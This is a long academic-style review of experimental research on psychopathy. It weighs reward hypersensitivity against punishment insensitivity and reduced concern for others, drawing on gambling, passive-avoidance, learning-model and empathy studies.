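A strong brain response to reward helps explain psychopathy only if it changes behavior. Persistence seems to be the clearest sign of such a change, because people with psychopathic traits often stick with a choice after it starts to bring losses. But insensitivity to punishment can also cause persistence. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary reward and punishment separately, which few of the classic tasks do.

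### A card game that gets worse

Newman, Patterson and Kosson published the best-known test of persistence in 1987. Before each card, the player decides whether to play it or stop for good. The deck has 100 cards in a fixed order. Nine of the first ten win money, eight of the next ten win, and so on until none of the last ten do. Ribes Guardiola, Poy Gil and colleagues (2015), in *Perseveración de respuesta y psicopatía subclínica*, used a Spanish version in which each card won or lost one 10-cent coin. A player's total rises and then falls:

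| Cards played | Winning cards in the last ten | Coins gained so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 30 | 7 | 18 |
| 40 | 6 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 60 | 4 | 18 |
| 70 | 3 | 14 |
| 80 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | −10 |

The best time to stop is after 40 to 50 cards. Suppose one player gives winning twice the usual weight and another gives losing half the usual weight. If they can judge the odds, both will play while the chance of winning is above one in three, so they will stop after 60 cards with 18 coins. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the number of cards played which player has the strong drive to win.

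In the original experiment, psychopathic prisoners played more cards and won less money than other prisoners. When the researchers imposed a five-second pause after each card, they no longer found a difference in cards played or money won. A pause does not make money worth less, so these prisoners probably did not simply place a high and constant value on it. But a brief urge might fade in five seconds. Newman's team preferred another explanation, in which a person intent on a reward takes in too little information about losses unless something interrupts them.

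In 2007 Moltó and colleagues repeated the game with prisoners and timed how long each player waited before the next card. Psychopathic prisoners again played more cards and won less. Players who waited less after losses tended to do worse, and so did players who waited less after wins. A weak response to losses would not explain why waits after wins mattered too, so the prisoners seem to have been hasty in general. The researchers traced the poor play to the impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle that the PCL-R measures, rather than to coldness or manipulation.

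This kind of persistence is not specific to psychopathy. Ribes Guardiola and colleagues list studies that found it in juvenile delinquents, aggressive children and pathological gamblers, and one that did not find it in psychopathic women in institutions. In their own experiment, they analyzed data from 62 male students and found no link between persistence and either main factor of the PPI. Students who scored high on one subscale, a carefree lack of planning, played more cards, and the subscale accounted for about 12% of the variation. This is modest support, because the researchers tested eight subscales against four measures of play.

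A similar pattern appears in the Iowa Gambling Task, in which some decks of cards offer tempting wins but lose money over time. Sutherland and Fishbein note that most people gradually abandon the bad decks, while psychopathic offenders keep choosing them. As in their own gambling study, the difference grows with experience, which suggests poor learning from losses.

### Learning which numbers to leave alone

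Passive avoidance tasks test restraint more directly. Numbers appear one at a time, and the participant learns by trial and error which ones to respond to. Responding to a losing number is a passive avoidance error.

Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 white male prisoners one of two versions of a learning task. In one, a correct response won money and a wrong one lost it. In the other, prisoners could only lose money, either by responding when they should have held back (a passive avoidance error) or by holding back when they should have responded. Psychopathic prisoners made more passive avoidance errors than nonpsychopathic prisoners in the version with rewards, but performed as well as them in the version without rewards.

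This experiment provides some of the best behavioral evidence that reward matters in psychopathy. If losing money made little impression on these men, they should have done badly in both versions. However, the experiment does not show that the reward attracted them more than other prisoners. An ordinary interest in winning could have the same effect on people who have trouble interrupting a response they have started.

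*Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) varied the size of the rewards and punishments. The study tested 19 psychopathic participants and 21 comparison participants on a task with eight numbers. Responding to four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and responding to the other four lost the same amounts. Psychopathic participants made more errors on the losing numbers. Larger rewards affected the performance of both groups, but larger punishments affected only the comparison group.

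These results favor punishment insensitivity over reward hypersensitivity. Reward learning looked normal, and responding to a losing number earned nothing, so even a strong desire for points gave participants no reason to respond to a number they knew was a losing one. A strong drive for reward could still have made them too ready to respond in general. That would explain extra errors, but not why a loss of 2,000 points deterred psychopathic participants no more than a loss of 1.

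The finding about the size of losses has not held up well. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* reports a repeat of the task with non-offending men and violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder, with and without psychopathy. Both groups of offenders tended to make more errors than the non-offenders, but the difference fell just short of significance (P = .06). The size of the punishment made no detectable difference in any group. If weak avoidance is real, it may therefore occur in violent antisocial men with or without psychopathy.

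In *Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information*, Blair, Morton and colleagues (2006) tested reward hypersensitivity more directly. They had 21 psychopathic prisoners and 19 others choose between pairs of objects, such as a duck and a raccoon. Each object won or lost a fixed number of points, from 100 to 1,600. The researchers reasoned that people hypersensitive to reward should be unusually good at choosing the better of two winning objects.

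| Choice | Errors, psychopathic group | Errors, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Between two winning objects | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| Between a winning and a losing object | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Between two losing objects | 22.4% | 8.9% |

The psychopathic group did not have the predicted advantage. It did much worse when choosing between two losing objects and somewhat worse when choosing between two winning objects, although the difference for winning objects was significant only in a one-sided test. Prisoners with stronger interpersonal-affective traits made more errors when choosing between losing objects, and impulsive-antisocial traits did not improve the prediction of these errors. In the card game, the impulsive traits mattered most, so the two tasks may measure different problems.

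The poor choices between two losing objects do not necessarily contradict Newman and Kosson's finding that psychopathic prisoners avoid losses normally when there is nothing to win. Trials with two losing objects were mixed with trials that offered rewards, so the prisoners never had a period in which they could only lose. Both results would make sense if the chance of winning somewhere in a task interferes with learning about losses.

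### A minute with nothing to lose

None of these tasks measures the approach drive alone, because each includes some risk of loss. In *Approach and Avoidance Motivation in Psychopathic Criminal Offenders During Passive Avoidance*, Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) added a period with no risk of loss. Prisoners pressed buttons as green lights came on beside them, and won 5 cents for every five presses that were fast enough. The computer adjusted the required speed so that everyone succeeded about 80% of the time. After a minute, a central red light warned that some green lights would now turn red, and pressing a button next to a red light cost 25 cents. Each prisoner went through this sequence four times.

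The researchers had planned to compare low-anxiety prisoners, 13 with psychopathy and 19 without. Over the four rounds, the psychopathic prisoners sped up more than the others during the minutes when they could only win, but not during the minutes when they could also lose. Their heart rates were also slightly higher while they worked for rewards (94 beats a minute against 91), though this difference was not significant. Fast responding and a raised heart rate are both signs of a strong behavioral activation system, so these results are direct evidence for a strong approach drive in psychopathic offenders.

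The difference in response to reward does not explain the low-anxiety psychopathic prisoners' lack of restraint, however. When the red warning light first came on, they pressed faster while the others slowed down. This happened in the first round, before that difference had developed. But they made no more passive avoidance errors than the others, averaging 3.8 against 4.8. Arnett and colleagues suggest that the warning came early enough for them to recover before they had to hold back.

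In a second experiment, 64 other prisoners worked to avoid losing 5 cents instead of to win it. Gray thought that the activation system also drives this kind of active avoidance, so a generally strong system should again have produced extra speed. The low-anxiety psychopathic prisoners were not faster, and they made fewer passive avoidance errors than the others (5.2 against 7.8). A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two experiments, so they do not establish that only rewards excite psychopathic people. An earlier experiment also went against the approach account. In *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths*, the researchers expected psychopathic prisoners to have unusually high heart rates after punishment because they would still be pursuing the reward, but their heart rates were lower.

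### From an unpleasant cue to an action

Threats restrain people partly through cues. A person who sees a sign of something unpleasant tends to hold back, even when the sign has nothing to do with what they are doing. Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, tested whether this transfer from cue to action is weaker in psychopathy. They compared 15 violent offenders from a forensic hospital, who had an average PCL-R score of 30.7, with 18 men who had no criminal record. The task had three stages:

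1. Participants learned, by winning and losing money, when to act. In some rounds, pressing a button steered a dot onto a symbol (approach), and in others it steered the dot away (withdrawal). Pressing was usually right for half the symbols, and doing nothing was usually right for the rest.
2. Participants learned what three combinations of pictures and sounds meant. One brought a juice they liked half the time, one brought a bitter liquid half the time, and a neutral one brought nothing.
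3. Participants returned to the symbols, with one of the cues now filling the background. The cue had no bearing on the right answer, so if they pressed more or less often with the bitter cue than with the neutral one, the cue itself was influencing their actions.

Across all participants, the bitter cue reduced pressing in the approach rounds and increased it in the withdrawal rounds. The offenders did not differ significantly from the other men. But among the offenders, the bitter cue held back action less in those with higher PCL-R scores. The published statistics imply a correlation of about .70, with a 95% interval from .29 to .89.

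Geurts and colleagues compared the bitter cue with a neutral one, so they could attribute the difference to the bitter cue. If they had compared it only with the pleasant cue, a difference could have come from either a weak effect of the bitter cue or a strong effect of the pleasant one. An earlier experiment with angry and happy faces had this problem.

Geurts and colleagues acknowledge that their task is not a valid test of reward cues, because in their earlier research, also with 33 people, the pleasant cue had no detectable effect on behavior compared with the neutral one. The same offenders might therefore also respond too strongly to signs of reward. They suggest that criminal psychopathy may require both problems, because the bitter cue's effect varied about as widely among the men without criminal records as among the offenders.

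The offenders seem to have registered the threat of the bitter liquid, but it did not seem to restrain their actions. If the cue had simply meant less to those with higher scores, it should also have encouraged withdrawal less. Instead, they tended to press more in the withdrawal rounds too (P = .059). During the second stage, they also had a stronger amygdala response to the bitter cue than to the neutral one.

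### Measuring how people learn

Errors alone cannot show whether someone learns slowly from losses, cares little about them or is too quick to respond. Researchers try to separate these possibilities by fitting a mathematical model to each person's choices. A simple version updates the expected value of a response, V, after every outcome:

new V = V + α × (ρ × outcome − V)

The learning rate, α (alpha), measures how much one outcome changes the person's expectation. The sensitivity, ρ (rho), measures how much the outcome matters to the person. Researchers can estimate both parameters separately for rewards and punishments, and can add a bias toward responding regardless of expected value.

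Suppose that a response always loses 1 point and that V starts at 0. With α at 0.5 and ρ at 1, V is about −0.88 after three losses. A slow learner with an α of 0.2 reaches only −0.49. Someone who also has an α of 0.5 but cares half as much about the loss (ρ of 0.5) reaches −0.44, and so behaves almost like the slow learner. After 20 losses, the slow learner is at −0.99 and the person who cares less is at −0.5, so researchers can use the model to tell them apart if there are enough trials.

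In *Conduct disorder is associated with heightened action initiation and reduced learning*, Pauli, Brazil and colleagues used this approach with 676 young people who had conduct disorder (a diagnosis for persistent and serious rule-breaking in childhood and adolescence) and 742 who did not. In a similar task, described in *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence*, young people see eight unfamiliar objects and learn to press a button for some to win points and to hold back for the others to avoid losing points. Pauli and colleagues found that those with conduct disorder learned more slowly from punishment but not from reward. They were also more inclined to respond, regardless of what they had learned.

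The sample is far larger than any of the prison samples, so weak learning from punishment is the best-supported finding here, at least for young people with conduct disorder. But a normal learning rate for reward does not rule out a strong appetitive drive. A person can learn at an ordinary speed that an object is worth 10 points and still want the points more than other people do. In this task, responding is the only way to win, so a readiness to respond could reflect either a strong drive or impulsiveness without any special interest in points. Researchers could distinguish the two by varying the reward, because a strong drive should make people more eager to respond when the reward is larger.

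*Impaired Punishment Learning in Conduct Disorder* directly tested punishment insensitivity against reward dominance (another name for reward hypersensitivity). The researchers again found slower learning from punishment and ordinary learning from reward, and concluded in favor of punishment insensitivity. In *Altered Neural Responses to Punishment Learning in Conduct Disorder*, Elster, Pauli and colleagues looked for the same problem in brain scans and, as the title indicates, found unusual responses related to learning from punishment.

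It is less clear whether callousness makes the problem worse. In *Impaired Punishment Learning*, callous traits were unrelated to learning rates among young people with conduct disorder. *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*, a scanning study of 178 adolescents, linked more severe callous traits to an unusual difference between responses to reward and to punishment. As with Pujara's comparison of wins and losses, either response could be responsible for the difference.

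Models of adult behavior suggest several kinds of poor learning. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, found that students with strong psychopathic traits updated their expectations less after avoiding a loss, although they performed the task as well as other students. PsyPost's *People with psychopathic traits fail to learn from painful outcomes* describes another experiment, in which people with such traits quickly returned to their original beliefs after pain. Both results can be explained without an unusual response to reward.

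Atanassova, Oosterman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring when to exploit*, used painful punishments and rewards chosen to suit each participant. People with stronger interpersonal traits, such as manipulativeness, learned less from rewards. People with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, learned abnormally from pain. They also learned more from rewards, according to PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning*. This is one of the few signs of unusually strong reward learning, but it is associated with callousness rather than with the impulsive-antisocial traits that Buckholtz and colleagues linked to dopamine. Brazil, Hunt and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, found that more fearless people made less use of their past rewards, so fearlessness does not seem to bring strong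 reward learning.

Experiments on rats offer another explanation. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, found that some rats kept making a punished response because they had not detected that it caused the punishment. These rats did not dislike punishment less or want the reward more than other rats. If the same is true of some psychopathic people, harsher penalties would do little to change their behavior, but making the link between act and penalty more obvious might help.

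### Impatience and regret

In real life, punishment often comes long after the reward. Psychologists call the drop in an outcome's value with delay "delay discounting", and the formula for delayed money can also apply to delayed losses. Suppose someone can gain 10 now in exchange for losing 12 in 30 days. If their impatience (k) is 0.005 per day, the loss counts as about 10.4 and they decline, but if k is 0.05, it counts as 4.8 and they accept.

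When the loss comes later in the weighted-choice model, steep discounting leads to the same choice as a strong reward drive or insensitivity to punishment. Researchers would have to vary the delay as well as the amounts to tell these explanations apart. An impatient person should become more cautious when the loss is immediate, but someone who barely responds to losses should not.

Violent offenders have not consistently shown impatience. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* reports that offenders with antisocial personality disorder were no more averse to delay than non-offenders, whether or not they also had psychopathy.

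Anticipating regret can also discourage a bad choice. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues tested this in *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making*. Participants made a choice, then learned that the option they had rejected would have turned out better. Those with high psychopathy scores were at least as likely as others to report feeling bad about it, but when they chose again, they did not avoid options they were likely to regret. Participants who took less account of future regret when choosing had been to prison more often.

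This result counts against the idea that psychopathic people lack negative feelings about their own mistakes. It still fits punishment insensitivity as a description of behavior, because the prospect of an unpleasant outcome had little effect on what they did next. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues suspect that psychopathic people have trouble predicting the consequences of actions and combining them with rules, drawbacks and goals. A strong attraction to the possible winnings could instead have outweighed the expected regret, but researchers could show that only by finding that regret guides these people's choices normally when the possible winnings are small. The participants regretted their own missed gains, so the result isn't evidence about guilt over harming someone else.

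Questionnaires are less helpful than these experiments because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Someone may agree with a common approach-scale item, that they go out of their way to get things they want, because they want things badly or because obstacles and risks do not bother them. Dickison and colleagues used a revised questionnaire with separate scales for approach, inhibition and the tendency to fight, flee or freeze. They compared these scales with the same four groups of traits they had compared with their brain measures, but the answers still depend on people knowing why they act. Among the inmates Pujara studied, more severe psychopathy was associated with stronger self-reported approach but not with weaker inhibition, which is nearly the reverse of what most of the learning tasks suggest.

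### How much requires a stronger pull toward reward

Most of this behavior could occur in someone with an ordinary desire for reward. Slow learning from punishment, poor choices between losses and the weak effect of an unpleasant cue all concern restraint. Reward does seem to matter in Newman and Kosson's experiment, since the psychopathic prisoners' errors depended on having something to win, but an ordinary reward could be enough to disrupt weak restraint. The clearest behavioral sign of an excessive response to reward is the extra speed that Arnett and colleagues observed, but their comparison included only 13 psychopathic men.

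The behavioral evidence is therefore stronger for approach dominance, which weak restraint alone can produce, than for reward hypersensitivity. A more decisive experiment would vary the size of the rewards and give the same people three versions of a task: one with only rewards, one with only punishments and one with both. If reward hypersensitivity is responsible, psychopathic participants should work unusually hard when they can only win, avoid losses normally when they can only lose, and make more errors in the mixed version as the rewards grow.

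## Is concern for other people intact?

Concern for other people can also keep someone from pursuing a reward. According to the strong form of the approach account, psychopathic people have this concern, but the pull of reward outweighs it. The account fails for anyone whose concern was too weak to restrain them in the first place.

Concern for other people can mean several things. A man deciding whether to cheat an elderly neighbor out of her savings may recognize that she would be frightened and ashamed. He may feel some of that distress himself without being asked to. He may also give her distress weight, so that it counts against the money. A skilled con man needs to recognize distress, but he doesn't need to feel it or give it weight. Only the weight corresponds to s in the weighted-choice model. Recognition and feeling still matter because people can't give weight to distress they don't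 notice, and they may give little weight to distress they don't feel.

### Recognizing what other people feel

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think, want or feel. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 142 results from 42 studies covering 7,463 people. People with stronger psychopathic traits did worse on tasks that test this ability. The relationship was stronger for interpersonal-affective traits than for impulsive-antisocial ones. It did not differ significantly between offenders and community samples, or between questionnaires and clinicians' ratings.

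Larsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 studies that used the PCL-R or a related checklist and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that there is little evidence that people with high checklist scores lack empathy. Only 182 of 1,672 results (about 11%) were statistically significant, according to *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary of the review.

Counting significant results is a crude method. Chance alone would make only about 84 of the 1,672 results significant, and 182 were. The studies averaged about 87 people, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of .20 less than half the time. Still, if the true correlation were .20 in every test, far more than 11% of the results should have been significant. The studies with more statistical power also had a smaller share of significant results (11%, against 19% in the weaker studies). Real effects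 should produce the opposite pattern, so selective reporting has probably exaggerated the deficit.

The two reviews can both be roughly right if the deficit is small. Song and colleagues pooled their results, which can reveal a weak relationship that most individual studies miss. They also left out tests of how well people recognize emotions in faces, which Larsen and colleagues included along with questionnaires about empathy. A prisoner who wants to make a good impression can easily claim to be empathic on a questionnaire, which would hide a real deficit.

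A low score on a theory-of-mind task does not always mean that someone can't read people. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel studied 92 healthy adults and found that those with more callous traits were less likely to read too much into what others were thinking. They may have speculated less because they were less interested in other people.

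### Concern that appears on request

Drayton and colleagues (2018) tested whether psychopathic people take in another person's point of view without being told to. They gave 106 male offenders a task in which a human figure stands in a room with dots on its walls. The offender sees all the dots, but only those in front of the figure are in its view. On each trial, the offender judges whether a number matches the count of dots in either his own view or the figure's.

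Suppose an offender sees two dots, one of them behind a figure who can see only the other. When asked how many dots they see themselves, the offender should answer two, regardless of the figure's view. Yet most people answer more slowly when the figure would see a different number, as if they had worked out its view without trying. This delay was smaller in offenders with higher PCL-R scores, and the offenders with the smallest delays also tended to have more assault charges.

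Poor effort or ability cannot easily explain the result, because ignoring the figure makes the task easier. When the question was about the figure's view, the psychopathic offenders' own view slowed them about as much as it slowed the others, so their deliberate perspective-taking seems to have been normal. *Thinking about Others' Minds* interprets the findings to mean that psychopathic people consider another person's perspective only when doing so helps them reach a goal.

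However, the task may not measure perspective-taking. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student research presentation, notes that other researchers found a similar delay when they replaced the figure with an arrow. The delay could therefore come from looking where something points. If so, the psychopathic offenders may have been better at ignoring anything outside the task, which would fit the explanation Newman's team gave for the card game. Noticing how many dots someone else can see is also very different from caring whether that person is hurt.

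Meffert and colleagues (2013) came closer to measuring sympathy. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men in three conditions. The men first watched films of hands touching each other affectionately, painfully or in other ways. They then watched the films again after being told to feel what the people in them were feeling. Finally, an experimenter touched the men's own hands in similar ways to identify which brain regions were active when they experienced the touch themselves.

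When the offenders watched without instructions, these regions responded less strongly than in the other men. The instruction to feel with the actors made the difference much smaller but may not have removed it. With groups of this size, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so a moderate deficit could have remained.

A small experiment with community volunteers had a similar result. In *Reduced multivoxel pattern similarity of vicarious neural pain responses in psychopathy*, 21 people felt painful pressure and watched live video of a stranger feeling it too. In people with more psychopathic traits, the pattern of activity in the left anterior insula while watching the stranger was less like the pattern while they were in pain themselves. The researchers did not find this relationship after prompting the volunteers to empathize.

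Other studies suggest that asking psychopathic people to imagine someone else's feelings is not enough to produce a typical brain response. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, 121 prisoners looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. The 37 with PCL-R scores of 30 or more had a typical brain response when they imagined their own pain but an unusual one when they imagined another person's. In a later study, described in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective*, psychopathic people had less brain activity than others when they took the perspective of someone who was afraid.

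Psychopathic people's response to others' suffering may depend on what they are asked to do. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, showed 88 inmates short scenes of people harming or helping one another. In some runs the inmates judged whether a scene took place indoors, and in others whether the action was wrong. Psychopathic inmates answered both questions as accurately as the others, but even when judging right and wrong, they had a weaker response to harm, relative to help, in the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. An instruction to feel with the victim might have had a different effect.

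These results do not clearly support either account. If psychopathic people were incapable of sympathy, instructions should not help. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) makes a related point about earlier research, in which participants mostly just looked at pictures while researchers recorded their reactions. A weak reaction under those conditions does not show that participants were incapable of a stronger one, because they may have paid little attention or had no motive to respond.

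But the approach account requires sympathy to be already active when the person chooses, not just an ability to feel it, because reward cannot outweigh a feeling that has not begun. During a robbery, no one instructs the robber to empathize with the victim. Meffert's films also offered no reward, so a competing reward cannot explain why the offenders responded weakly the first time. If a strong appetitive drive were their only abnormality, they should have responded normally when there was nothing to win.

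We also don't know what participants do when an experimenter tells them to empathize. Someone could comply by imagining a blow to his own hand, which would activate many of the same brain regions even if he felt no sympathy for the person in the film. A better test would add a choice after the instruction, such as whether to exert effort or give up money to spare that person pain. If the instruction changed the brain response but not the choice, the apparent recovery of empathy would reflect little concern for the other person.

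### The price of another person's pain

The experiments in which people trade money against electric shocks measure more directly how much weight people give to others' pain. Crockett and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of healthy volunteers during this task. Greater reluctance to profit from a stranger's pain was associated with a weaker striatal response to the money. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, varied with the amount of money earned from the stranger's pain but not from the volunteer's own. It also varied with how blameworthy a harmful choice would be. The researchers infer that this region helps reduce the value of ill-gotten money.

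If they are right, concern for others can make a reward less appealing, not only act against it as a separate force. Suppose that concern halves the value of dishonest money, so that $10 feels like $5. Someone without concern would respond to that $10 twice as strongly as someone with it, but only someone with a strong appetitive drive would also respond unusually strongly to $10 earned honestly.

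The volunteers were not chosen for psychopathic traits, but Crockett and colleagues (2014) measured these traits in an earlier experiment with the same kind of choice. People with more of the traits were less averse to shocks both for themselves and for a stranger, as a strong drive for money would predict.

The pattern could equally come from a weak dislike of pain. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026) summarizes a review of studies in the general population. The review suggests that people with psychopathic traits may be less bothered by their own pain and have weaker brain responses to other people's pain. Someone who barely minds a shock may sincerely think a stranger won't mind it much either. To test the strong-drive explanation, researchers would need to replace the shocks with something that psychopathic people dislike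 as much as everyone else does.

*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* found a correlation of almost exactly zero between antisocial traits and aversion to harming others among dementia patients. The 95% interval runs from roughly −.31 to .31, so a modest relationship remains possible, but the result is not evidence that more antisocial patients cared less about a stranger's pain.

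Imaginary choices are harder to interpret. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several in moral dilemmas. When participants also received information about the emotions involved, those with stronger interpersonal or antisocial traits were more willing to make the sacrifice, while those with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, were less willing. These choices are probably a poor measure of concern, because a person can refuse out of indifference to the people who would be saved. If refusing were a sign of sympathy, callous people should have been the least likely to refuse.

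### When cruelty is itself rewarding

The accounts so far assume that hurting someone is at best neutral for the person who does it. In *Inverted Social Reward* (2014), Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues tested whether people with psychopathic traits enjoy hurting others. They gave questionnaires to 505 adults online and then to 110 men, mostly students, in London. One questionnaire measured four groups of psychopathic traits. The other measured how much people enjoy different kinds of social contact, with items such as "I enjoy embarrassing others" and "I enjoy treating others fairly."

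Each cell gives the correlation in the first sample, then in the second. The affective and interpersonal columns together correspond to the interpersonal-affective traits, and the lifestyle and antisocial columns to the impulsive-antisocial traits.

| Enjoyment of | Affective | Interpersonal | Lifestyle | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty and using others | .63, .56 | .65, .60 | .50, .36 | .60, .32 |
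| Kindness and fairness | −.43, −.26 | −.39, −.02 | −.27, −.12 | −.45, −.22 |
| Frequent sex | .15, .30 | .14, .31 | .34, .45 | .05, .16 |

Every group of psychopathic traits was linked to enjoying cruelty in both samples. The link to enjoying kindness less was weaker, and in the second sample it was significant only for affective traits. Foulkes and colleagues call this pattern "inverted" social reward, in which people enjoy being cruel but not being kind.

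The correlations don't fully support that description. A positive correlation means that people with stronger traits agreed more, or disagreed less, with statements about enjoying cruelty. Many of them may have only found cruelty less unpleasant than other people did. Someone can also enjoy kindness less than average and still enjoy it. The two questionnaires also overlap, since admitting to being callous on one nearly answers the questions about cruelty on the other.

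Even so, the finding suggests a third explanation of psychopathic behavior, in which people differ in what they find rewarding. A person might have an ordinary desire for money and an ordinary sensitivity to reward in general, but also find it rewarding to humiliate or control people. In the weighted-choice model, s would then be negative, because harm to the victim would be part of the gain. If s is −0.75, a harm of 8 adds 6 to the attraction of the act, which outweighs an expected punishment of 4 even with no money at stake. Neither low concern nor a strong desire for money predicts cruelty that brings no other benefit.

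This kind of enjoyment also requires the person to notice the victim's suffering, or at least the victim's loss of control. Foulkes and colleagues do not know whether people enjoy the suffering or the loss of control. The difference matters for prevention, because someone who wants power might find a harmless way to get it.

There is limited brain evidence that psychopathic people enjoy others' suffering. Psychopathic prisoners showed extra ventral striatum activity when they imagined another person in pain, which may be a sign of enjoyment. Yoder and colleagues found that inmates with stronger interpersonal-affective traits had a larger dorsal striatum response to harm than to help, but they used a lenient statistical threshold. The striatum also responds to things that are surprising or important without being pleasant, so neither result establishes enjoyment. In *Reward processing in autism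 spectrum disorder and psychopathy*, McLaughlin, Petrinovic and Blackwood (2021) searched for brain-scanning studies of psychopathy and social reward and found none.

Foulkes and colleagues tested social reward with a reaction-time task. The men in the second sample pressed a key quickly to win points, which appeared beside a pound sign in one version and a Facebook "Like" symbol in the other. The researchers expected men with more psychopathic traits to respond faster for money, but the correlations between traits and speed were all close to zero. But the points had no cash value and everyone received the same £10 for taking part, so this is weak evidence against reward hypersensitivity.

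Men with stronger interpersonal traits were faster in the "Like" version relative to the money version (r = .30 when the chance of a point was even, and .27 when it was certain). They also said they enjoyed admiration slightly more. The wish for approval is a social motive, but it need not come with sympathy. A manipulative person may care a great deal about what others think of him but very little about what happens to them, so we can't infer sympathy from other social motives that work well.

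### People with only some of the traits

The case for intact concern depends on which psychopathic traits a person has. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) is a news report on a study by Goodhew and Edwards, in which 300 mostly young adults answered questionnaires about empathy and psychopathic traits. Together, three kinds of empathy accounted for 58% of the variation in callousness but only 8% in antisociality. Callous people reported sharing others' feelings less and having less sympathy. Antisocial people reported only that they were worse at seeing things from another person's perspective.

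The 58% figure is probably inflated, because questions about callousness and sympathy overlap heavily. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), a broader meta-analysis of 14 studies and 5,328 people, found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of −.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy, or sharing what others feel. Psychopathy therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in affective empathy, which is enough to matter but far from a complete absence of feeling. The contrast between callousness and antisociality is more informative than either percentage, because the same people answered the same empathy questions.

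Brain scans of healthy men support the same conclusion. Seara-Cardoso and colleagues (2015) measured the men's responses to pictures of other people in pain. After adjustment for the overlap between the two groups of traits, responses were weaker in men with stronger interpersonal-affective traits and stronger in men with stronger impulsive-antisocial traits (Psychonomic Society, *Watching your brain wince*). A stronger response does not necessarily mean more sympathy, because someone who is easily upset may care mainly about ending his own discomfort. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that impulsive people misbehave because others' pain does not affect them.

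Some evidence points the other way. In the experiment with 21 volunteers, people higher in self-centered impulsivity responded less similarly to their own pain and another person's, as did people higher in coldheartedness. The PPI's self-centered impulsivity factor includes egocentric manipulation as well as poor planning, so its selfish part may be responsible. Impulsive-antisocial traits also correlated with more enjoyment of cruelty in both of Foulkes's samples, although those correlations were not adjusted for callousness. The same traits can also have different causes, since one person steals because he cannot resist and another because he sees no reason not to.

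A defender of the approach account can reply that most tests of prisoners find no empathy deficit, and that instructions can bring out a response that seemed to be missing. Prisoners watching films of strangers' hands for a small payment may be bored, and a weak response to such films may be poor evidence of how they respond to a friend or a child. A strong reward could also suppress ordinary concern only while the reward is available, and none of these films or dot tasks was designed to detect that.

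The best defense of the low-concern account is that most of the tests with normal results involve recognizing emotions or describing oneself, and a person can do both without caring about others. When researchers have measured unprompted responses to another person's pain, people with stronger interpersonal-affective traits have repeatedly shown weaker responses, even when no reward was present. The ability to sympathize when asked would not protect a victim if the offender never had a reason to use it.

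For people high in both groups of traits, the low-concern explanation is more convincing, but it doesn't rule out a strong drive as well. Their unprompted concern is probably reduced, which leaves less for reward to outweigh. This is consistent with the combined explanation that Buckholtz and colleagues proposed, but not with the strong form of the approach account. Intact concern is quite plausible in people who are impulsive and antisocial without being callous, although no study described here has shown that they give others' pain a normal weight when a tempting reward is available.

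A PCL-R score of 30 requires traits from both groups, so the people whom the strong form of the approach account fits best would score below 30. Many studies of psychopathic prisoners would place them in the comparison group.

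## Does a stronger reward response come first, and what happens when dopamine is changed?

Most of the adults in these studies had been breaking rules for years before anyone measured their response to reward, so their way of life could have shaped that response. Children have had less time for this to happen, so studies of young people give a better idea of what comes first. Experiments can show whether drugs that act on dopamine change how people treat one another.

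### Reward and punishment in young people

*Antisocial Behavior, Psychopathic Features and Abnormalities in Reward and Punishment Processing* (Byrd, Loeber and Pardini, 2014) reviews behavioral and brain-scanning research on whether antisocial youth respond abnormally to reward, punishment or both, and whether any abnormality is greatest in those with psychopathic features. Murray and colleagues (2022), summarizing the scanning research, report that antisocial youth have generally had a weaker response to reward, the opposite of what reward hypersensitivity predicts.

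Finger, Marsh and colleagues (2011) ran one of the studies behind that summary, *Disrupted Reinforcement Signaling in the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Caudate in Youths*. They scanned 15 healthy youths and 15 with strong psychopathic traits and either conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder, a milder diagnosis for persistent defiance. Both groups did a passive avoidance task in which pressing a button for four drawings won 100 points and pressing it for four others lost 100.

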